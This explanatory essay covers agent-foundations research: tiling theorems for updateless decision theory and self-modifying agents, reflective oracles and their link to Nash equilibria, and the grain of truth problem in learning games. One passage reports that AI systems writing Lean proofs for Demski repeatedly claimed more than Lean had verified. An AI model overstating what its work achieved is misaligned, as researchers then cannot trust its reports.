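Some philosophers try to reconcile the theories by saying that UDT identifies the best policy while the older theories identify the best action. Demski rejects this view in *Coherent Care* (2026) because he thinks an agent is a collection of decisions with a continuing purpose rather than a string of separate ones. He also admits that UDT has a drawback. The older theories need only the agent's present beliefs, but UDT also needs a prior, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should include. The dispute matters less for tiling, because an agent that will refuse to pay the $10 on heads has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, whether or not refusing would be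 the right choice at that point.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

For observation o, take the action a with the highest E(u | I respond to o with a).

Here u is utility and E is the expected value under the prior. Dai found that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

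Let q be the probability that it gives to its other choice being red, whatever it does now. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is better if q is more than 2/3. An agent with such a prior presses red both times and gets $5, although it knows that green twice would pay $10. (If it could not tell the two occasions apart, it would know that both choices must match and would press green.)

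Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses together:

Take the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

It compares green twice with red twice directly and picks green.

### The theorem for UDT 1.1

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because every such policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. A policy without self-modification is its own effective policy. The original policy and its replacement therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.

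The word "strictly" matters in this theorem and the ones after it, because an agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same may still modify itself.

Assuming Policy Fairness comes close to assuming the conclusion, because applying it to the right pair of policies is enough to show that self-modification has no value. Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied instead because UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in a single calculation, which leaves the agent no later decision-maker to trust. The agent already knows how it will respond to every observation, which the Vingean principle rules out for any successor worth building. The calculation is also infeasible in practice. With only 300 possible observations and two possible responses to each, there are 2^300 policies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

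### Trusting a choice not yet made

UDT 1.0 chooses each response when the time comes, so a theorem about it can involve real trust. But the theorem needs an assumption that excludes cases like the two buttons. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other response is red. Pressing red then has an expected value of $4, and pressing green $2. If the agent can also press green and fix its other response as green, that option is worth $10, so it modifies itself.

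Demski and colleagues first tried an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own response. The agent with the buttons violates this condition, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse than pressing red each time.

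Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness together imply that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it did strictly prefer some self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is exactly as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the pretended modification must then look at least as good as the real one, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues objected to their own theorem. The agent trusts its later choices only because they have assumed that it thinks well of them, which they called a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their next theorem requires the agent to reason about how it decides. It has five assumptions, which we can state for a controller that chooses a morning dose and an evening dose:

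- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the fixed response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying is worth as much as the outwardly identical action, given that the agent will make the fixed response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Some pair of doses is the best. Suppose the evening dose will be the one from that pair, whichever it is. On that supposition, the agent expects at least as much utility as the best pair is worth. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
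- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the evening dose that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know which doses it will choose.

In the morning, the controller considers giving a small dose and fixing the evening dose as a large one. It can reason as follows:

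1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this modification is worth the same as a small dose now and a large dose tonight.
2. No pair of doses is worth more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning dose on the supposition that tonight's dose will be the one from the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that evening dose is also the one that will look best by itself.
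5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the controller will choose the evening dose that looks best by itself. The supposition therefore adds nothing.
6. So the modification is worth no more than the best morning dose without any modification.

The controller reaches this conclusion without working out the evening dose, so the argument has the form the Vingean principle requires. The argument fails at line 4 in the two-button case, because red looks best by itself but green is part of the best pair.

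### How much the assumptions already contain

The Limited Self-Modification assumption severely narrows the conclusion, though it does not favour it. The theorem does not cover a new program for a power grid, which would change a great many responses at once, or an action that commits the agent to an endless chain of rewrites. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the assumption considerably, but think that some limit will remain for agents that learn, since an agent can never finish observing the consequences of a modification that changes it forever.

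Under Fine-Grained Fairness, the agent's only possible reason to modify itself is to obtain a different response later. The assumption also makes forcing a response equal in value to learning that one will give it. This equality may not hold for every updateless agent. A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, thought that UDT probably fails to tile because an agent at an earlier step makes a different decision from its later self. The theorem does not answer this objection, because it assumes that deciding early brings no gain or loss.

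Action Coordination removes most of the agent's remaining reason to modify itself, because a later choice that always fits the best joint plan needs no correction. An appendix to the paper gives a variant with the stronger condition that learning one response never changes which other response is best. That condition rules out the two-button problem for every agent, whereas Action Coordination allows the problem for an agent that already expects to press green.

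The Knowledge of Decision Procedure assumption presupposes little of the conclusion, but it requires the agent to be certain about its own later behaviour, and a logical inductor never becomes fully certain about that.

Demski and colleagues criticised the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption most. An agent can reasonably know that the best option is the best, but this assumption also requires it to value that option correctly, or overestimate it, before finding out which option it is. They considered this almost a violation of the Vingean principle, since Deep Blue's programmers could not have said exactly how good its next move would be. Because the assumption permits overestimates, an agent with groundless confidence in its later choices can also satisfy it.

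Together, the last three assumptions make the agent certain that its later choice will fit the best plan, and make it assign that choice at least its full value. These beliefs are most of what trust means, and the theorem shows that they are enough to make self-modification pointless. It doesn't show how a real agent could acquire them.

### An agent that needs time to think

The proof also contains expectations about expectations, because the agent estimates what it will estimate later. The 2013 logic of Christiano and colleagues allows such reasoning without contradiction, but no program can compute it. Demski and colleagues therefore turned to logical induction. But UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. It may begin by giving 1 + 1 = 3 a probability of 90 per cent, and an agent should not let such a prior govern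 everything it does later.

They used another version of counterfactual mugging to describe what they want instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some demonstration tosses first. How UDT uses these tosses depends on Omega:

- Suppose that on tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after the tosses you saw. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row it is 11/12, so you should refuse.
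- Suppose instead that Omega considers all the tosses you might have seen, and gives you $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. You should then pay even after ten heads in a row, because a policy of paying in that case too raises your chance of the $100 whenever the coin lands on tails.

So UDT uses new information unless it has a reason not to, such as a predictor who ignores that information. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way. They do not know how to guarantee this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only been thinking.

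One answer is to treat the agent's whole list of current prices as its observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced that day. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to give these long sentences probabilities, so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on learning the new list. His conditions still allow an inductor to give the long sentences probabilities that make it certain its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem for a version of UDT 1.0 that reasons this way, though they expect even that result to be "woefully unrealistic".

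### Later attempts

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that are certain to work. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, as Demski explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). This is closer to a physical machine, where any action might damage the hardware, but Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. According to his writing notes (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, who suggested letting instances of UDT communicate. With the two buttons, for example, a message from the first instance would mean that the second didn't have to guess.

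*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed 2026 manuscript, tries to weaken the assumption in its title. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof do not magnify the error. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same choices over many rounds and learns from the rewards. If the learning conditions hold, the average error shrinks to zero.

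Errors can continue forever even if their average approaches zero. For example, an agent's average preference for modifying itself approaches zero if it strongly prefers to do so only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A single irreversible modification in one of those rounds would end the tiling.

The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's response to one observation gives it no information about its response to another. In the manuscript's example of what happens without this assumption, what each action brings depends on the agent's other response. Action A brings 0.9 and action B brings 0.8 in the first case, and they bring 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. A is better by 0.1 in both cases. But if choosing A implies the second case and choosing B implies the first, the agent values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it prefers B.

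The manuscript describes two ways to do without this independence. First, the agent can restrict itself to situations where its chosen action is at least as good as any alternative, whatever its other response, a condition it can check for itself. But it may then miss the best overall policy. Second, the agent can commit to exploration, trying every pair of responses infinitely often but in an ever smaller share of rounds. It then learns what each pair is worth and no longer needs an argument about argmaxes. This works only if average rewards stay constant, and an insulin pump that learned this way would have to keep trying every pair of doses on its list, including dangerous ones. Exploration also replaces abstract trust with trying every alternative, which an agent can rarely do with a successor more capable than itself.

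Both routes assume that the successor uses the same logical inductor as its parent. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor has its own, which is the usual case when one agent builds another.

Demski has since turned to that case. According to the page *Abram Demski* of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. He now represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. Both agents update on what they learn in the ordinary way, so the model sets aside the problems that UDT was meant to solve.

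Demski's post *What Comes With Cheap Math* (2026) reported possible results from two months of work on this model with Anson Berns and AI systems. The AI systems wrote the proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the Lean statements of the theorems, and he had several times found large gaps between what the AI systems claimed and what Lean had verified.

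## What is a reflective oracle?

A parent agent reasons about a successor that does not exist yet, whereas two equally powerful reasoners playing a game have to predict each other.

Game theory uses mathematics to study choices whose results depend on several parties, but it usually leaves open how players make those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by first listing the players, then adding each player's options and how much each player values every outcome. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano objected in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that the real world contains no such list. They argued that players are physical objects like rocks and clouds, so an agent should be able to treat another agent as one more part of its environment.

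The game of matching pennies shows why this is hard. Two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, the matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs the matcher, and so on forever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent thinks he thinks.

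A better method of prediction would not help. If the matcher is certain to play heads and the mismatcher can predict this, the mismatcher plays tails. But if the matcher can predict that, it plays tails too, so it was not certain to play heads. Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a machine can perfectly predict the players in a game only if it is not one of them. More powerful machines have the same problem with one another. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether a given ordinary program will ever stop. A program with access to one can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict another program with the same access.

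Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each option. If both players choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theorists disagree about what the probabilities mean. Players may leave their choices to chance, or the probabilities may only describe how uncertain their opponents are about what they will choose. Fallenstein and her co-authors looked for a setting in which the probabilities arise from the players' attempts to predict one another.

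### The definition

In *Forum Digest*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) traced the idea of reflective oracles to a post in which Fallenstein let agents predict one another using a logical truth predicate. Christiano suggested using programs instead of logic. The finished paper appeared with one on AIXI in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*.

A reflective oracle O is a device that programs can consult while they run. These programs can also flip coins, with any fraction as the probability of heads. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. O answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. M may itself consult O, and a program may even ask about itself. For every program M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, O has to follow three rules:

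- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

O draws a fresh answer each time a program asks, even if the query is the same. Without this condition, the mismatcher could ask O the matcher's question, see the answer the matcher would get, and win every game.

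A program can use the oracle to measure a probability to any desired precision. Suppose M outputs 1 with a probability of 62 per cent. The oracle answers yes when asked whether the probability exceeds 1/2, no for 3/4, no for 5/8 and yes for 9/16. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten questions the range is less than a thousandth wide. The program never has to run M, so it avoids the endless loop of the two players. But it is not guaranteed to find the exact value, because questions about nearby fractions never rule out a tiny difference, and the oracle may give either answer at the exact value. The probabilistic logic of 2013 left the same gap in a system's knowledge of its own probabilities.

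The three rules do not cover programs that may run forever, but an appendix by Fallenstein and colleagues extends the definition to them. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stop. The oracle answers as though this program output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, in effect dividing the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) still uses this version of the definition.

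### A program that does the opposite

We can try to defeat a reflective oracle the way the program D defeated perfect predictors. Let M query the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and there are three possibilities:

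- If 1 − x is more than one half, the oracle must always answer 1. Then x is 1, and M never outputs 1.
- If 1 − x is less than one half, the oracle must always answer 0. Then x is 0, and M always outputs 1.
- If 1 − x is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. It answers 1 half the time, and M outputs 1 half the time.

Only the third possibility avoids contradiction. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with even odds.

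Other versions of the trick also fail, because the oracle only has to be right about the odds. If M queries the oracle about a probability of 30 per cent and outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. M could also repeat its original query 1,001 times and output the opposite of the majority answer. Because each answer is equally likely to be 1 or 0, the majority is too, and M still outputs each digit half the time.

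### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle has to follow the rules for every program at once, and each program's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers about many other programs. Fallenstein and her co-authors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such an oracle is possible. The proof for the 2013 logic used the same theorem.

A candidate in this proof consists of two lists. The first gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for every program, a claimed probability that it outputs 1. We revise the first list by applying the three rules to the claimed probabilities in the second. For a query (M, p), the new probability of the answer 1 is 1 if the claimed probability for M is greater than p, 0 if it is less than p, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

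We revise the second list by looking one step ahead in each program:

- If M stops and outputs a digit, its new value is that digit.
- If M carries out an ordinary instruction, its new value is the old value of the program that remains.
- If M flips a coin, its new value is the average of the old values of the two programs that may remain, weighted by the odds of the coin.
- If M consults the oracle, its new value is an average of the same kind, with the candidate's odds for the oracle's answer as the weights.

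Since a tie allows many values, each candidate has a collection of permitted revisions. These collections meet the same three conditions as in the 2013 proof, so a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own collection. That candidate's first list follows the three rules, given the claims in its second list. We can also show, by looking ahead one step at a time, that each claimed probability is correct for a program that is certain to stop. The first list is therefore a reflective oracle.

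Repeating the revision may not find it. For the program that does the opposite, suppose we start with a candidate in which the oracle always answers 1 and the program never outputs 1. After four revisions we return to the same candidate without reaching one half. Leike and colleagues describe the original proof as non-constructive, because it shows that an oracle exists without giving a way to build one.

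### Agents that consult the oracle

To build a player from the oracle, Fallenstein and her co-authors gave an agent a program that simulates its world, including the agent itself. The agent follows causal decision theory. It replaces its own choice in the simulation with action 0 or action 1, leaves everything else as it is, and values each result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent cannot estimate the value of an action by running the simulation many times, because the world may contain another agent that is doing the same. It uses a comparison program E instead, which does the following:

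1. E simulates the world once with action 1 and notes the utility, u₁.
2. E simulates the world once with action 0 and notes the utility, u₀.
3. E outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise outputs 0.

E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, instead of running E, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns.

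Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. Dividing by $20 gives them values of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. An agent with more than two options can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

If the world contains a second agent of this kind, E simulates that agent too. The simulation always finishes, because the second agent only asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer. The questions are circular, since each agent asks about a program that contains the other. An oracle that follows the three rules has to give suitable answers to both questions at the same time.

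### A lopsided game

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies prefers to match on heads. The first number in each cell is the matcher's payoff, and the second is the mismatcher's:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let action 1 be heads for both players. Let h be the probability that the matcher plays heads, and g the probability that the mismatcher does. We halve the matcher's payoffs to fit the scale from 0 to 1. Heads is then worth g to the matcher and tails is worth (1 − g)/2, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability

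(g − (1 − g)/2 + 1)/2 = 1/4 + 3g/4

For the mismatcher, heads is worth 1 − h and tails is worth h, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability

((1 − h) − h + 1)/2 = 1 − h

If g is more than 1/3, the first probability is greater than one half, so the rules require the oracle to always tell the matcher to play heads. The second probability is then 0, so the oracle must always tell the mismatcher to play tails. That makes g equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If g is less than 1/3, the matcher always plays tails, so the mismatcher always plays heads and g is 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore g must be exactly 1/3.

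The mismatcher plays heads a third of the time only if the oracle answers the mismatcher's question at random, and the oracle may do that only if 1 − h = 1/2. So h must be 1/2. Both questions are then borderline, and the oracle has to answer 1 to the matcher half the time and to the mismatcher a third of the time. These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The oracle's answers supply all the randomness in the agents' choices, and neither agent has the fraction 1/3 in its code. At these odds, the matcher expects 2/3 from either choice (on the original scale) and the mismatcher expects 1/2, so neither has a reason to prefer one set of odds to another. The mismatcher's odds are 1/3 because any other odds would make the matcher's choice predictable. In ordinary game theory, it is puzzling why a player would keep to the exact odds that make its opponent indifferent. Here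 the odds follow from the requirement that the oracle be right about both programs, so neither player has to keep to them for that purpose. This explains the equilibrium only for players that have such an oracle.

### The theorem and what follows from it

The general result covers any number of agents of this kind that choose once, at the same time, between two actions. The payoffs are the world program's expected utilities for each combination of actions. Each agent asks the oracle one question, about its own comparison program. The agents' probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows the three rules on these questions.

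Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game of this form with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. To construct this oracle, we first set its answers to the agents' questions to the probabilities in the chosen equilibrium. The fixed-point proof lets us fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that follows the rules for all other queries. By the theorem, the answers we fixed also follow the rules.

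jessicata summarised the result as a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. This is a little too strong for any single game. Two oracles may lead to the same equilibrium in matching pennies and differ in their answers about other programs.

Fallenstein and her co-authors also did the reverse, turning questions about programs into a game. Their method works for a finite list of queries if the programs make only queries on the list and there is some limit on how often they can make them. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says, the game has three players. The first chooses the oracle's answer. Its payoff is one half if it answers 0 and the probability that the program outputs 1 if it answers 1.

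That payoff must not depend directly on the first player's own choice. If it did, answering 1 would make the program output 0, so the player would always prefer to answer 0. The program would then always output 1, and the answer 0 would be wrong. A second player therefore provides the answer that the program receives, and a third plays a variant of matching pennies against the second so that, in equilibrium, the second answers 1 with the same probability as the first. That probability is one half, as before. For a list of this kind, any standard method of finding Nash equilibria will find suitable answers for the oracle.

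Because these agents reason causally, they still defect against their own copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Taylor tried to base a version of updateless decision theory on reflective oracles. She found it unsatisfactory because an agent would act as though its decision determined only the actions of exact copies, and not those of an opponent running the same algorithm in another programming language.

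### Who chooses the equilibrium?

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to the left or to the right. Both get 1 if they keep to the same side by the rule of the road, and 0 if they collide. If action 1 is keeping to the right, each driver's comparison program outputs 1 with the same probability as the other driver keeps to the right. Three sets of answers follow the rules:

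- The oracle always tells both drivers to keep to the right.
- It always tells both to keep to the left.
- It tells each to keep to the right half the time, and they collide half the time.

In all three cases, each driver has chosen the best action given the other's probabilities. Their code doesn't determine which case they are in. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point", so the choice of oracle already settles part of what one might expect a theory of rational play to explain.

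A designer cannot exclude the third case just by requiring an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The oracle serves every program, including a spectator that cannot influence the drivers but gets a higher payoff when they collide. Any safer outcome would lower the spectator's payoff, so the third case meets this requirement. The designer would also have to work out which programs are playing the game, perhaps from which programs query the oracle about which others.

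The drivers also have to use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle sends everyone to the right and the other's sends everyone to the left, they will collide every time. Each oracle is right about all the programs that consult it, but neither driver has a correct model of the other. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for players in the real world. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption also makes sense for an agent predicting itself, but it would need some other defence for two AI systems built by rival companies.

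### What no program can compute

No ordinary program can calculate, even to within 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Suppose a program C could. Let M′ be a program that runs C on the query "does M′ output 1 with a probability greater than one half?" and outputs 0 if C's estimate is above one half, and 1 otherwise. M′ contains no randomness, so it always outputs the same digit, and the oracle must answer the query with certainty. C's estimate is therefore close enough to show which answer the oracle gives. But M′ then outputs the opposite digit, which makes the oracle's answer wrong, so C cannot exist.

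The earlier program asked the oracle and received a random digit, so it could not defy the odds. M′ would calculate the odds themselves and always respond to them in the same way. This is why the oracle must stay out of reach of ordinary calculation. (A program that keeps revising its answers can approach some reflective oracles, which matters for agents that learn.)

Reflective oracles do not generally solve the halting problem either. To find out whether a program halts, we could write a second program that runs the first and then outputs 1, and ask the oracle whether the second program outputs 1. If the first program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it never halts, the oracle may still answer yes, because it can assign the missing probability to either digit. Leike and colleagues proved that no method of this kind works with every reflective oracle.

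This freedom also allows a vast number of different oracles. An oracle's answers about programs that never stop could encode any sequence of digits, including one that no program can generate. According to Wyeth and colleagues, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. Two designers who specify only "a reflective oracle" may therefore mean very different oracles.

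### The button with an oracle

The freedom at the boundary also brings back the procrastination paradox. Take the endless line of agents that want a button pressed, no matter when, and let action 1 be waiting and action 0 be pressing. For each n, a program Bₙ is supposed to report whether agent n or a later agent presses. It cannot check the whole line, so it outputs 1 if agent n presses, and otherwise uses the oracle to draw a digit with the same odds as B₍ₙ₊₁₎. The oracle then has to treat every Bₙ as certain to output 1:

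1. Suppose that for some n, Bₙ outputs 1 with a probability below 1.
2. B₍ₙ₊₁₎ outputs 1 no more often than Bₙ, so its probability is also below 1.
3. Waiting is then worth less than pressing to agent n, so the oracle must tell it to press.
4. If agent n is certain to press, Bₙ is certain to output 1, which contradicts line 1.

So waiting and pressing look equally good to every agent, and the oracle may give either answer. With some oracles an agent presses the button, but with others every agent waits, and the button is never pressed even though every Bₙ outputs 1. Each Bₙ then gets its 1 from the next program. The rules allow this because they require the oracle to be right about the programs' outputs, but don't require those outputs to result from an agent pressing the button.

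Discounting restricts what the oracle can return. If each step of delay again reduces the value by a tenth, waiting is worth at most 0.9, and the agent's comparison program outputs 1 with probability at most 0.45. The oracle must then return 0, so the agent presses at once.

Discounting also rules out a positive value for waiting if every agent waits. If the first agent still valued its position at 0.5, the next would have to value its own at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, the one after that at about 0.62, and so on. By the seventh step the value would be above 1, the most that the button can be worth. The only consistent value is therefore 0.

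Leike and colleagues proved that an agent collecting rewards forever can follow an optimal strategy with the oracle's help if the weights on future rewards have a finite sum and a program can compute both the weights and what remains of the sum after each step. The agent can calculate an action's value up to some step, and later rewards can add no more than the remaining weight. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the agent looks further ahead, and the oracle settles any comparison that the calculation leaves undecided. This method fails for the undiscounted button, because a press counts in full however late it comes. Wyeth and colleagues used the discounted result to show that several players in an endless game can all respond optimally to one another if each knows the others' strategies.

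## Can agents that learn about one another reach equilibrium?

Players seldom know one another's strategies in advance. A player can start with a list of strategies that its opponents might follow, give each a probability, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who do this while playing the same game repeatedly, and who always choose what is best by their current beliefs. They proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually follow. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

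A player with a grain of truth cannot keep making bad predictions. Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies plays heads every time, and the matcher initially gave this strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. The matcher therefore gives any run of heads, however long, a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Each time heads comes up after the matcher rated it at 50 per cent or less, the probability it gives the whole run at least halves. Ten such rounds would take that probability below 1 in 1,000, so there can be at most nine.

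The theorem assumes little else about the players. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, a player has to know its own payoffs and see every move, but it doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or to assume that they play well.

### Best replies that are not on the list

A grain of truth is easy to arrange when only one player is learning. When both are learning, each plays its best reply to its own beliefs, and the other player's list of possible strategies has to include that reply.

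Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example where this works. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and each starts with probabilities over a list of strategies the other might use. For each number t, the list includes the strategy g(t), which cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, switching earlier if the opponent defects. The list also includes the strategy that never defects first but defects forever once the opponent has defected. Once either player has defected, every strategy on the list keeps defecting, so the best reply is to defect too. Until then, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating, if ever. Its best reply is therefore on the list, whatever probabilities it started with. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

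This closed circle is easy to break. Leike and colleagues note that it fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. To see why, suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each round counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. A player thinks its opponent is equally likely to be g(0), which always defects, or tit-for-tat. If it plays as well as possible after the first round, its totals are:

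| First move | Against g(0) | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
| Defect | 10 | 29.3 | 19.65 |

So the player should defect first. If the opponent cooperated, it must be tit-for-tat, and the player should then cooperate from the second round on to win back its cooperation. No strategy on the list defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. An opponent with the same list would therefore give this behaviour a probability of zero, and could not use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after seeing it.

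Adding the new strategy to the list may not be enough, because the opponent would then hold different beliefs and might have a new best reply that is also missing. The players need a list that already contains every best reply to beliefs about the list itself, and finding a large list of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

None of the obvious lists of strategies is suitable. A list with only one equilibrium strategy for each player works, but leaves the players nothing to learn. There are uncountably many possible strategies, so no prior can give each one a positive probability. The computable strategies are few enough, but the best reply to a mixture of all of them is, like AIXI, not computable, so it is not on the list.

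Other results suggested that no good list exists. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that for a class of repeated games that includes matching pennies, no list can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The list still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy on the list that randomises, there is a deterministic one whose every move has at least some fixed probability under the first.
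- Each player always has a nearly best reply on the list.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added small random amounts to the payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both moves look equally good. With the random amounts added, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players choose definite moves. Either they fail to predict each other, or one can predict the other's next move and exploit it.

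### Putting the reasoner on its own list

Reflective oracles made a suitable list possible. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor took as their hypotheses all the worlds that a program can generate with the help of a reflective oracle. Solomonoff's method of prediction mixes its hypotheses, giving more weight to shorter programs. With the oracle, this mixture is itself one of the hypotheses, because a program can sample from it:

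1. Draw a program at random, with the probabilities that the prior gives.
2. Let it generate a history. If this differs from what has really happened, discard it and start again.
3. If it matches, output the next digit that the program generates.

Since this sampler is a program with access to the oracle, other programs can query the oracle about it. An agent that uses the mixture can also query the oracle to find out which action is better, as in the one-shot games. A version of AIXI built this way is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it can appear in the worlds it considers.

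An oracle that never answers at random would not work. Kusum explains that the best predictor for programs with such an oracle always needs a stronger oracle than theirs. If the programs are given that stronger oracle, their best predictor needs an even stronger one.

A year later, Leike and colleagues used their result on optimal strategies to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a best reply to each prior over the class that a program with the oracle can approximate from below. Every hypothesis gives complete predictions, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may run forever. Each player treats its opponents as part of the environment, so its hypotheses already include other players of the same kind.

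Wyeth and colleagues explain that such a class escapes the impossibility results because it lacks Nachbar's third property. If all the programs are numbered, a contrary strategy can query the oracle in round t for what program t would do and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so in some round it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes.

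Foster and Young's argument fails here because it requires payoffs that can be any real number, and programs can generate only countably many games. The oracle can also produce exact ties between moves, because the probabilities it fills in affect how good each move looks.

### An oracle in the limit

The original existence proof was non-constructive, but Leike and colleagues described a program that approaches a reflective oracle. It numbers all possible queries and works in stages. At stage k, it does the following:

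1. It proposes a probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, in multiples of 2^−k.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for at most k steps each, using the proposed answers. A program that needs more time, or asks a question that is not yet on the list, counts as giving no output.
3. It checks the oracle's rules against these partial results. For example, if a program already outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer to that query must be 1.
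4. If the proposal passes, the program goes on to stage k + 1, where it may adjust each earlier answer only slightly. If no adjustment passes, it goes back and tries another proposal.

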